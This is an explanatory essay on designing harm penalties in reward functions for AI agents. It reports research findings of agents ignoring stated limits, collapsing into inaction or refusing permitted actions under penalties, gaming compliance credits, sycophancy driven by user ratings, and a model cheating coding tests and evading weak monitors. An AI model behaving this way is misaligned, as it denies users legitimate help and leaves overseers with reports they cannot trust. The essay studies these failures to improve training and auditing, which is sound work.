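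Suppose the refund agent must check a customer's identity before opening her account. Φ is +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and β is 0.5. In a group of four failed conversations, the two with the check each get a reward of +0.5 and the two without it each get −0.5. Training then reinforces the check even though nobody got a refund.

The covariance term can undo this. Suppose the two conversations without a check succeed, because skipping it saves time, and the two with a check fail. The rewards are 1 − 0.5 and 0 + 0.5, so all four conversations earn 0.5 and the model learns nothing from the group. If the designer set β any lower, training would favour skipping the check, even if a program detected every violation.

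In RLVP, a rule engine, an ordinary program that reads the agent's actions, attaches −λ to the text in which the agent took a forbidden action and +β to the text in which it took the compliant one. This helps when a refund conversation runs to twenty messages, because the penalty falls on the message that broke the rule. Training scales these scores separately from the outcome score instead of adding the two together. On the file tasks, combining the same scores into a single total doubled the number of attempts the agent needed to learn.

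### Four design rules and the collapse into inaction

Li and Shi give four rules for penalties of this kind:

1. Penalise a specific act that a program can verify and that the outcome reward doesn't cover.
2. Keep the outcome reward, so that the penalty only steers an agent that already has a reason to act.
3. Pair the penalty with a credit for the compliant act.
4. Make sure that the agent can discover the compliant act during training, and that it can't game the measure.

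The second rule guards against what they call the inaction trap, in which an agent that can only lose points does best by doing nothing. They tested this on mathematical proofs, penalising a 30-billion-parameter model for each failed proof step and giving it no rewards. Success fell almost to zero in all three training runs. When they added a credit for progress, two runs still collapsed and the third reached full success.

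An outcome reward may be too small to prevent the collapse if the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose a refund agent succeeds in 10% of conversations, earning one point each time, and breaks a rule in 30%, losing 0.5 points each time. Its average score is 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05, so it would score higher by ignoring its email. A credit of 0.1 in the other 70% of conversations raises the average to +0.02, which makes answering worthwhile again.

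A credit can't reinforce something the agent never tries. In another of Li and Shi's tests, the agent had to read an access-control file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but changed nothing. The agent never read the access-control file, even when its instructions stated the rule, and every method that relied on rewards alone ended with a success rate of zero. After one demonstration, the agent succeeded every time on new tasks.

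### How well RLVP worked

The main evidence that RLVP reduces harm comes from system-administration tasks in TerminalBench, a set of command-line problems. Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with the outcome reward alone and five times with RLVP. RLVP cut violations by 82%, from 3.71 per episode to 0.66. Task success was about one in ten under both methods (0.122 and 0.097 respectively). The reduction is large, but an agent that fails nine tasks in ten has little to gain by breaking rules. Li and Shi expect the benefit to persist in more capable models but say this still needs testing.

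Li and Shi also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on simulated customer service. With a rule-based penalty, it averaged 0.38 violations per episode and a success rate of 0.33. When the same model judged its own conduct instead, it averaged 0.94 violations and never succeeded. The success rate with the rule had a standard deviation of 0.47 over three runs, about what would result if one run always succeeded and the other two never did, although Li and Shi call the rule decisive in every run.

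The rules helped least on τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline customers' requests under a written policy. General rules about checking before acting led the agent to stop making risky changes altogether. Rules taken from the airline's policy, such as a ban on modifying basic-economy bookings, did not have this effect. Even so, average reward rose only from 0.10 to 0.35 with these rules, while training on the outcome alone raised it from 0.09 to 0.50. Li and Shi explain that the rules identify which changes are allowed, but the hard part is working out which allowed change the customer wants.

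All these models are small by current standards, and Li and Shi have not tested the method on live calls. People also had to write the penalties by hand, although on the file tasks three general rules based on the type of tool worked almost as well. Li and Shi also have a commercial interest. They produced the paper with Pine Copilot, from Pine AI, whose assistant makes phone calls and handles customer service for its users. They directed the work by voice while a coding agent planned and ran the experiments and wrote the text. They do report unfavourable results, including an early 2.4-fold speed-up that became a slowdown when they repeated the run.

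### Tests by other researchers

Stronger evidence for rule-checked penalties comes from tasks that the agent can do. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model jobs that it could finish acceptably with its own computation and a limited number of requests to an outside service. The instructions stated the limit, but the software didn't enforce it, and on every job the agent could do more real work and earn more reward by exceeding it. The penalty was one point for any run that broke the limit.

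| | Before training | Trained on work alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Runs that finished the job within the limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Average work done under the limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Average work done when extra requests were allowed | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on work alone made the agent more productive partly by teaching it to ignore a rule in its instructions. The penalty reversed this without making the agent avoid outside requests. When Shen allowed more requests, the penalised agent used the extra allowance in 93.8% of attempts.

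Shen gave no credit for compliance and used no demonstrations of compliant runs, yet the agent still didn't learn to do nothing. It could already reach the minimum goal in every attempt, so it would always have lost some reward by doing nothing. Li and Shi's third rule may therefore matter mainly for agents that seldom succeed.

The required size of the penalty is easy to state. If V_s is the highest reward available with a violation and V_c the highest without one, the best policy is compliant only when:

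λ > V_s − V_c

Shen could calculate or bound these values because the tasks were artificial, but a shop wouldn't know the most its agent could gain by breaking a rule. A single penalty per run is also the same for ten violations as for one, so it gives an agent that has already gone over the limit no reason to avoid further violations.

Some of the compliance carried over to other work. On 32 new tasks in which the rules for releasing a product changed midway, the penalised agent finished 89.1% without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the agent trained on work alone. Penalties were less effective at repairing an agent that had already learned to break the rules. When only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded a violation, the rate of profitable violations still reached 97.9% on the outside-request jobs after 128 updates.

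In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) studied agents under prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. A program checked each action against rules derived from a written policy. Yu trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer its own successful, compliant runs to runs cut off just after a forbidden action. The share of runs with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, and successful attacks fell from 12.4% to 0.5%. When Yu instead used failed runs that broke no rule as the rejected examples, violations fell only to 31.9%, so the improvement depended largely on the violations the program had flagged.

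Some of that improvement came from the agent avoiding actions, including permitted ones. The trained agent made 2.2 permitted payments per hundred runs, down from 24.4, and its success rate on travel tasks that required a change dropped from 64.3% to zero. In a separate airline test, one trained agent made no changes in 60 simulations but still passed 31.7% of them, compared with 21.7% for the untrained model, presumably because some requests should be turned down. A designer who looked only at success and violations would have seen an improvement in both. Yu caught the problem by also counting changes. Yu suggests that an agent needs to see both permitted and forbidden uses of a tool to learn the difference, though even that wasn't always enough.

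In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) wrote rules about the order of events, such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation". A program calculated the share of rules each run satisfied, weighted by importance. After they trained a 4-billion-parameter model partly on this score, its accuracy on two unfamiliar kinds of workflow rose from 7.7% to 46.2%, and its compliance score from 0.63 to 0.80. The result is encouraging, but the tools did only simple arithmetic, and half of the reward came from correct answers and similarity to a reference solution.

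### Is a checked rule really un-gameable?

An agent can't flatter or persuade a rule engine, which is an advantage over learned judges. Li and Shi go further and ask for a target that is "un-gameable", but their evidence for that standard is mixed. In the proof experiments, they compared five reward signals and wrote down in advance the easiest way to game each one. One signal gave credit for any valid proof step, however useless, and the model trained on it still did well in all three runs. The comparison clearly shows that a penalty alone fails, but it is much weaker evidence on whether gameable signals fail.

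The credit for compliance is easier to game than the penalty. In a software-repair test, Li and Shi gave an 8-billion-parameter model credit for running tests and making checkable edits. By the end of training, it was running tests 7.6 times per attempt in one run and 12.9 in another, but it fixed almost nothing. Li and Shi regard the extra testing as better engineering discipline, but accept that some of the rise follows directly from rewarding it. The penalised habits, such as repeating a failed command, also became rarer, which supports their reading. A refund agent given similar credit might check the same customer's identity several times.

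A rule can also differ from what its author intended. As Yu puts it, a checkable reward is "exact with respect to its predicates, not to the author's intent". The program marked 71 successful training runs as violations, and in 26 of them it had refused the action the user asked for. Elkoussy and Perez had a rule that every name in an answer must appear in the agent's search results, which an agent can satisfy by refusing to answer.

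*Write Once, Check Many* (2026) reports that auditors found similar errors in an existing set of airline and retail conversations, where the rule-based labels didn't match the written policy. For example, when a customer asked to fly from "New York", the program treated a booking from JFK as something she hadn't mentioned, so training on that label would penalise an agent for understanding her request.

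Consistently overlooking a side effect does more damage in training than making random errors. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a theoretical result that training can tolerate random mistakes as long as the checker approves good runs more often than bad ones. But a rule that misses a side effect misses it in every run of the task, so the agent gets the same wrong lesson each time. Yu recommends replaying the untrained agent's runs through the checker before training to find legitimate requests that it refuses. This finds rules that are too strict, but it wouldn't reveal a harm that no rule mentions.

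Even a correctly written rule may be only a rule of thumb, which Knox and colleagues count as a fault in a reward function. A rule against phoning people who have asked not to be called penalises the harm directly, because the call is what they objected to. A rule requiring identity checks is a rule of thumb for preventing fraud. Skipping a check usually harms nobody, and an agent can carry one out correctly and still pay the wrong person.

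### Customer harms that no rule detects

Only part of a service policy can become checkable rules. In *NOMOS* (2026), Yu, Tony Kim and Jang Won Choi used a language model to extract candidate rules from written policies and a program to remove defective ones. They ended up with 10 rules from 79 candidates for an airline and 5 from 53 for a retailer. Some of the discarded candidates may have been duplicates, but 37% of the airline's and 13% of the retailer's had structural defects.

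Forbidden acts may also be a small part of what goes wrong for customers. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested agents on customer-management tasks, and in 91.2% of 2,640 trials they broke none of the stated prohibitions. Most failures came from unfinished work. A customer loses as much when an agent abandons her refund request as when it refuses the refund.

Policy A from the refund example could pass every rule in this section and still wrongly refuse ten people in every hundred. A program can catch some of these refusals, such as one made inside a thirty-day return window. It can't determine whether a jacket arrived torn or the customer tore it, or whether a technically accurate reply misled the customer into giving up. It could count the messages the customer had to send, but a conversation might be long because the agent was stalling or because it was being careful. Harm can also come from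 a series of actions that are each permitted.

Li and Shi's method leaves these cases to the outcome reward. If that reward is for "ticket resolved", a wrongful refusal still earns it in full, but rewarding "ticket resolved correctly" requires a person or a system to judge what the shop owed.

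## The case for scoring harm with a model of human judgement

A refund agent tells a customer that sale items usually can't be returned. That is true of most shops, but this one accepts them within thirty days, and the customer gives up a valid claim. A program is unlikely to flag the sentence, and the refund log contains no refusal because she never made a formal request. Most people who read the conversation and knew the shop's terms would see what went wrong.

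People can often recognise misleading advice or humiliating treatment without being able to write down a formula for it. Some developers therefore train a cost model on people's judgements of sample conversations and use its scores as H.

### How a cost model learns

Raters who score harm from one to ten may use the scale differently, so developers usually ask which of two answers is worse. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If C is an answer's harm score, the probability that a rater calls answer A worse than answer B is:

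P(A worse than B) = σ(C_A − C_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as A's score rises above B's.

Suppose A is the misleading reply about sale items and B is a curt but accurate one. An untested cost model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of −0.5. The difference is 2, so the model predicts that 88% of raters would call A worse. If a rater calls A worse, the training loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is −ln 0.88, or 0.13. If she calls B worse, the loss is 2.13, and training will push the scores towards each other and eventually past each other.

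Comparisons alone can't show whether either answer is acceptable. Adding 2 to both scores leaves the difference unchanged, so every prediction stays the same. This shift would not matter for a plain penalty, but a limit needs a fixed zero. Dai and colleagues, whose Safe RLHF method enforces such a limit, therefore also asked raters to label each answer as harmful or harmless. The label s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one, and each label adds −ln σ(s · C) to the loss. In effect, the training compares each answer with an imaginary one that scores zero, exactly on the boundary.

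| Part of the loss | Scores 1.5 and −0.5 | Scores 3.5 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater calls A worse than B | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Rater labels A harmful | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Rater labels B harmless | 0.47 | 1.70 |
| Total | 0.80 | 1.86 |

The second pair of scores ranks the answers correctly but puts the harmless answer on the wrong side of zero, which incurs a large penalty because of the label.

Dai and colleagues had raters check each answer against 14 categories of harm and call it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. When asked about harm and helpfulness separately, raters agreed with one another 66.5% of the time about harm and 69% about helpfulness, compared with 61.7% when asked for a single overall preference. They still disagreed on about a third of the harm comparisons, so a model had no agreed answer to learn in those cases.

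The cost models from the three rounds of training correctly predicted 74% to 76% of the harm rankings. They were more accurate, at 85% to 96%, in predicting whether an answer's score should be above or below zero. A designer who uses only the sign of the scores can therefore trust them somewhat more than one who relies on small differences between them.

### Alarming words and harmless answers

Pandit and colleagues argue that cost models of this kind react to alarming words instead of meaning. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. The reply says that it can't be done without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF cost model gave this reply a score of 0.80, well into the harmful range above zero. It gave 0.70 to another reply, which refused to help someone get sensitive information from government databases and warned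 that social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets) was dangerous and unethical.

They trained a replacement without any comparisons, using 2,500 prompts and answers labelled safe or unsafe. They deliberately included harmless answers that contain sensitive terms, such as a lesson on ethical hacking. The replacement is a classifier built on Llama 2, an older open model, and it gives each answer a score between 0 and 1.

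To compare the two cost models, the researchers generated answers to 1,000 prompts with the Safe RLHF chatbot and with their own, and human experts checked the results.

| Answers written by | Scored by | Passed as safe | Of these, experts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF chatbot | Safe RLHF cost model | 94 | 86 |
| Safe RLHF chatbot | New classifier | 786 | 714 |
| Pandit and colleagues' chatbot | Safe RLHF cost model | 230 | 217 |
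| Pandit and colleagues' chatbot | New classifier | 898 | 842 |

When either cost model passes an answer, experts agree that it is safe more than 90% of the time, but the older model raises more false alarms. Experts confirmed that at least 714 of the Safe RLHF chatbot's answers were safe. The older model passed only 86 safe answers, so it wrongly flagged at least 628. A refund agent trained against such a model might learn never to mention fraud or a customer's legal rights, even when the customer needs to know about them.

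The gap was just as wide on XSTest, an outside set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful questions with harmless ones containing frightening words. On the two chatbots' answers, the new classifier scored 0.91 and 0.96, close to the human verdicts of 0.89 and 0.92, while the older cost model scored 0.07 and 0.32.

This is good evidence that the older model fails on harmless text with alarming words, but weaker evidence about ordinary conversations, since Dai and colleagues found an accuracy of about 86% on their own test data. Much of the difference may be because Pandit and colleagues' test prompts include many jailbreaks, which are requests written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Pandit and colleagues also report that their chatbot answered 106 of 120 unseen jailbreaks safely, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF, but their own cost model scored the answers.

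They explain the false alarms partly by mathematics. Five answers to one prompt make ten pairs but need only five labels, so they argue that comparisons can outweigh labels. Suppose one safe answer has a score of −0.9 and raters consistently call another safe answer slightly worse. With two comparisons for every label, the best-fitting score for the second answer is about +0.1, which classes it as harmful.

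That calculation doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which adds both answers' labels again for every pair, so an answer that appears in four comparisons has its label counted four times. With equal numbers of comparisons and labels, the second answer's best score is −0.45. Comparisons raise its score, but in this example they can't raise it above zero.

The choice of training examples may therefore matter more than the switch from comparisons to labels. Dai and colleagues tried a plain safety classifier as the source of their penalty, and it reduced harm much less than their combined model did. Pandit and colleagues changed both the examples and the type of data at once, so their results can't show which change mattered more.

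Their classifier has its own faults. It learned from yes-or-no labels, which didn't distinguish a slightly risky tip from detailed instructions for a crime. The labels also marked any text with a possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. When the researchers raised the penalty weight to 30, every answer fell within the classifier's safe range, but many became much less helpful. A high weight increases the penalty for a cost model's false alarms as well as for its correct ones.

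### Scoring sheets with negative points

A single harm score doesn't show what was wrong with an answer. HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI released in 2025, instead uses a scoring sheet for each conversation. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and it covers 5,000 health conversations.

Each line of a scoring sheet describes something an answer might do and is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which follows the HealthBench procedure, explains that a negative line subtracts points when the bad behaviour is present. Physicians decide what counts as harm and how much it matters, and a language model, GPT-4 in that study, only checks whether each line applies.

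A sheet for the refund agent might look like this:

| Line | Points | Misleading reply | Accurate reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the return terms for this item | +8 | 0 | 8 |
| Explains how to start a return | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| Is polite | +3 | 3 | 0 |
| Leaves the customer thinking she has no claim | −9 | −9 | 0 |

An answer can earn at most 16 points, so the misleading reply scores −6/16, or −0.38, and the accurate one scores 13/16, or 0.81. A critic can see exactly why the misleading reply lost points and can argue that −9 is too lenient.

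Developers could use such a sheet as a reward, though HealthBench itself is a test. Points for good features could then offset the penalty for harm, as in any other weighted sum. A reply that politely gives the terms and the procedure, then adds a sentence that convinces the customer she has no claim, would still earn 16 − 9 = 7 points. HealthBench also averages over conversations and sets a negative average to zero, so a model can score respectably despite a few dangerous answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that performance fell by a third in the worst cases, even though the best models had doubled their average scores within a year.

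Someone also has to write a sheet for each kind of conversation, and its lines can cover only what that person thought of. Unlike a programmed rule, a sheet can include a line such as "leaves the customer thinking she has no claim", which takes some understanding of language to check.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI took a different approach to combining scores when it trained GPT-5. Its earlier models learned either to answer a request fully or to refuse it, mainly according to what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how this went wrong with one of these models, o3. It gave full details when asked in neutral, technical language how to ignite a firework compound from a distance, but refused when asked for the same details in a slightly more suspicious tone.

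Their alternative scores the answer instead of guessing at the intention. One model gives a safety score, s, between 0 for a severe violation of OpenAI's content policy and 1 for none, with minor violations in between. A second gives a helpfulness score, h, on the same scale. The reward is their product:

r = h · s

An answer can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering a safer alternative. Invented scores for the firework question show how the product differs from a subtraction.

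| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Safety standards and where to get training | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus some technical detail that breaks the policy slightly | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

No amount of helpfulness can compensate for a severe violation, as it could with a fixed penalty. But an unhelpful refusal also earns nothing, so the reward treats it as no better than the full instructions. The third answer scores higher than both only because the reward counts indirect helpfulness.

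The fourth answer scores highest, although it breaks the policy. Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximising helpfulness within safety constraints, but the formula acts as a strict limit only at s = 0. For minor violations it applies a penalty that grows with helpfulness, because a fall in s removes a share of h.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, which differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the version trained with the method was safer when the user's purpose was unclear and about equally safe otherwise. When the purpose was harmful, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity, though they think the extra failures were probably mild.

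Grading by severity also seems to have made the remaining failures less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 was a stronger model in many other ways, so the difference can't be due to the safety training alone.

### Feeds that subtract predicted complaints

Social media companies have for years used harm scores learned from users instead of paid raters. A feed's ranking formula is similar in form to a reward function, though it doesn't train an agent. A model predicts how likely a particular viewer is to like, share or report each post, and the formula takes a weighted sum of these probabilities.

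The recommendation algorithm weights that Twitter, now X, published in 2023 are out of date, but they show how heavily a company can penalise complaints. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists −369 for a predicted report and −74 for other negative feedback. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, welcomed the high weight on clicks such as "not interested" because it let users improve their own feeds, but warned that platforms change their weights often.

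X released new code for its feed algorithm in January 2026. CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026) describes a system designed to increase positive actions such as likes and reduce negative ones such as blocks. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 15 predicted actions, including reports, blocks, mutes and "not interested" clicks. Social Media Today lists the weights in a later version as −234 for a report, −59 for a mute, −43 for "not interested" and −31 for a block.

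*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post whose author read the code with the help of AI, explains that the weights multiply a viewer's predicted probabilities, not the number of reports a post has received. Some users misread the weights and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes, because a like is worth only 0.5. If a viewer has a predicted 10% chance of liking a post, that adds 0.05 to its score, and a predicted chance of a report of about one in 4,700 is enough to cancel it. Reports are so rare that a small weight on them would have almost no effect.

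The weights don't rank harms by seriousness, because they partly correct for how often people take each action. X penalises a predicted mute more than a predicted block, but this doesn't mean that X considers muting evidence of a worse experience.

The predicted chance of a report is also partly a proxy, like the complaint count in the refund example. Sometimes a complaint is close to the harm itself. A viewer who clicks "not interested" didn't want the post, so showing her fewer like it is an improvement. In other cases, complaints are a poor measure of harm. A false cure for cancer may delight the people who see it and produce no reports, while an accurate post on a divisive subject may attract many. A person defamed by a post may never see it in her feed, and the formula counts only the viewer's reactions. Complaints are an even worse measure of the harm from misleading advice, because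 the people it misleads don't know enough to complain.

### The GPT-4o withdrawal

OpenAI ran into this difficulty in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model tried to please users, not only by flattering them but also by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

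The update had added a term to the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this change and others together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Giving user ratings more weight can make a flattering answer beat a candid one, even if the main signal stays the same. Suppose the candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings are added with a weight of 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.88 to 0.78. At a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 1.05 to 1.00. This can happen even when the ratings record what users liked with perfect accuracy.

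The timing of the feedback made the problem worse. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user rates an answer within moments of reading it, but someone who acts on bad encouragement may regret it weeks later.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, and the chatbot's memory of past conversations may have contributed in some cases. The episode therefore doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings, but it is strong evidence against treating customer satisfaction as a sufficient measure of harm, because the approval came from the people at risk.

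### Fresh labels, more judges and outside checks

Defenders of learned harm scores can reply that OpenAI's mistake was to use convenient user ratings instead of careful judgements about harm. They also have several ways to keep a cost model accurate.

Developers can collect new labels as the chatbot changes, because a cost model trained on an early chatbot's answers may be unreliable on a later one's. In each of three training rounds, Dai and colleagues generated answers from the current chatbot, paid people to judge them, and trained new cost and reward models. The cost model's accuracy at separating safe from harmful answers fell from 96% in the first round to 85% in the second, probably because the obvious cases had gone. A team that kept using the first model would have had no sign of this. Repeated labelling is expensive, which Dai and colleagues list as a limitation of their work.

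Developers can also use more than one judge. Yuan and colleagues do this in a simple way by scoring helpfulness and safety separately, so an answer's charm shouldn't raise its safety score if both models work as intended. Using two judges for the same harm could expose mistakes by either one, with people settling the disagreements. That works only if the judges usually agree. Pandit and colleagues' two cost models disagreed on at least 692 of the Safe RLHF chatbot's 1,000 answers, so people would have to check most of them. If both judges had been trained on the same raters' judgements, they might agree much more often but make the same mistakes.

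Outside reviewers can catch errors that automated scores share. Yuan and colleagues hired reviewers to compare answers to 2,000 prompts, and three to five people judged each pair. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's content policy or know which model had written which answer. They rated 90% of answers from the new version of the test model safe, compared with 87% for the version trained on refusals. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. This is better evidence than another automated score, because the new version could not have got this result just by agreeing with OpenAI's policy. However, the reviewers were not specialists in each subject, and they didn't see what later happened to anyone.

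Agreement with experts doesn't guarantee good training either. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that the damage from a wrong score depends on which answers the chatbot is likely to give. A wrong score for an answer it almost never gives usually has little effect. So does too low a score for a poor answer, since training would discourage that answer anyway. Some mistakes help, because too low a score for a mediocre answer can keep the chatbot from getting stuck on it.

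Two cost models could therefore both agree with experts 90% of the time and still produce very different refund agents. One might make its mistakes on strange replies that the agent never writes, while the other regularly approves the misleading reply about sale items. Shang and colleagues developed accuracy measures that take this into account, and these usually predicted the results of training better than plain accuracy did, though the relationship was sometimes still weak. Their theory covers only a simplified case with one prompt, but they tested its implications on real language models.

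Outside checks are useful only if they can stop a release. Before OpenAI released its GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, because the standard test results looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for flattery at the time. It has since promised to add one, and to block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when user ratings are favourable.

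## The case for keeping the harm measure out of training

The outside reviewers who compared OpenAI's models gave useful evidence partly because the models were not rewarded in training for pleasing those reviewers. Some people would apply the same principle to harm measures by keeping some of them out of the reward function and using them only for audits. A refund agent trained at length to lower its complaint count may end up with a low count without treating customers well.

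### Selecting with a test instead of training on it

Matt MacDermott (2025) makes the argument with numbers in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. His example is about whether an AI system is aligned, meaning roughly that it aims at what its developers intended, but the arithmetic also applies to refund agents. Suppose only 10% of a developer's training methods produce an agent that treats customers fairly. The developer has a test that 90% of fair agents pass and 90% of unfair agents fail, but a small adjustment would let any unfair agent pass while staying unfair.

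If the developer penalises failing the test, training will probably make that small adjustment. Nearly every agent will then pass, but still only one in ten will be fair.

Suppose instead that the developer saves the test for the end of training, discards any agent that fails, and starts again with another method. Of every 100 agents, 9 of the 10 fair ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 unfair ones. Half of the agents that pass are therefore fair, five times the share under the penalty with the same test. MacDermott acknowledges that the result for the penalty is a guess about how training behaves, while the result for testing at the end follows from the setup.

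He also accepts that a reserved test helps little when few agents are fair and the test is weak. If 1% of agents are fair and fair agents are only twice as likely to pass, an agent that passes has a 2% chance of being fair. Combining tests helps if their errors are unrelated. In the first example, passing a second such test of the same quality would raise an agent's chance of being fair from 50% to 90%.

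A commenter on the post objects that training methods probably succeed or fail together. If none of them works, each unfair agent still has a 10% chance of passing, so a developer who tries ten methods has a 65% chance of seeing at least one pass. A pass after nine failures therefore deserves less trust than a pass on the first attempt.

### What it costs to reserve a measure

The agent never learns to avoid a harm that only the reserved measure detects. Suppose the shop can find out only from customer interviews that its agent gives misleading advice about sale items. If the shop reserves the interviews for audits, nothing in the reward discourages that advice. An audit can reveal the problem, but the shop then has to change the training in some other way and hope the next agent does better.

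Discarding agents is also expensive. Only 18 in 100 pass in MacDermott's example, so the developer needs five to six complete training runs on average. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that a company might discard several $10 billion runs, but not indefinitely. A company that can afford only one run may have to release an agent that failed.

The reply also disputes the idea that reserving a good test always leads to a better agent. By Bayes' rule:

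odds that a passing agent is fair = [P(pass | fair) ÷ P(pass | unfair)] × odds that any agent is fair

In MacDermott's example, 10% of agents are fair, which is odds of 1/9, and a fair agent is 9 times as likely to pass the test as an unfair one. An agent that passes therefore has even odds of being fair (9 × 1/9). Training on the measure may make the test worthless, so that fair and unfair agents are equally likely to pass. But if the same training raises the share of fair agents to 60%, an agent that passes has a 60% chance of being fair, which is better than the 50% chance without the training.

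Penalising measured harm during training can plausibly reduce that harm for some measures. In the text games and the system-administration tasks, penalties removed most of the violations that reward-seeking had added or left in place. A shop that kept its count of wrongful refusals out of training to keep the count trustworthy would give up its most direct way to reduce those refusals. It would lose much less by keeping out only the interviews held a month after each ticket, because they are too slow and expensive to guide training.

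### Training on one measure and auditing with another

Developers can train on some measures and reserve others for auditing. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) recommends this compromise and says its success depends on whether the two sets of measures have the same errors. ("CoT" is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) The refund shop could train on programmed rules and a cost model, then audit with interviews. If the agent learned to fool the cost model with polite phrasing, the interviews would still find customers who hadn't got their money back.

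Keeping a measure out of the reward doesn't guarantee that it will continue to work. Aether Research's *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* (2026) describes tests on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The researchers gave the model programming tasks on which it could cheat by writing code that produced only the answers a visible test checked. The reward was the task score minus λ times a suspicion score. In some runs that score came from another language model reading the answers, and in others from a probe, a simple classifier that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The researchers then checked how well the measures left out of the reward still distinguished cheating from honest work.

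Training against a probe made all the language-model monitors worse, and training against a weak monitor tended to make the probes worse. But Qwen seldom evaded the strongest monitor, and training against that monitor made most of the other measures more accurate.

In one run against a weak monitor, Qwen learned to repeat hundreds of times that its code was perfect. The weak monitors stopped detecting the cheating, while the strong ones still detected it but also began to rate honest answers as suspicious, probably because those contained the same claims. For one strong monitor, the probability of rating a random cheat as more suspicious than a random honest answer fell from 99.6% to 81%.

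Aether Research also found that, after training, reserved monitors often gave cheats lower suspicion scores than before but still scored them above honest work. An auditor who kept the old threshold would therefore miss the cheats, but could still catch them by setting a new one. These results come from one small model in one environment, and many of the estimates are imprecise, but they show that a developer needs some evidence that a reserved measure still works after training.

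Checking the reserved harm measure during training would reveal a gradual decline. But a developer who adjusts the training after every check gradually turns the measure into a target.

A measure kept out of training can also enter it by accident. OpenAI found that some of the graders it used in reinforcement learning had received models' chains of thought, which safety researchers read for signs of misconduct. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no change in its score for how much the reasoning reveals. OpenAI did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood sees moderately strong evidence that the accident did no important damage.

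### What an audit examines

An audit of the refund agent would cover the harm measure, the reward function and the agent's actual conduct.

The auditor can check the measure by interviewing customers from a random sample of tickets, including those that ended without a complaint. This would have exposed the agent that discouraged complaints, because the auditor would have found about ten wrongly refused customers per hundred both before and after the complaint count fell. Some customers don't know that they had a valid claim, so the auditor also has to compare the tickets with the terms of sale.

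Checking the reward function means reading its formula, weights, discount factor and any date after which the shop stops counting harm. Knox and colleagues' eight checks help with this, as does Beale and colleagues' advice to inspect the highest-scoring strategies.

The auditor estimates how often the agent's conduct causes harm. When harm is rare, this takes far more cases than one might expect.

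### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose an auditor checks n independent tickets and finds no wrongful refusals. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

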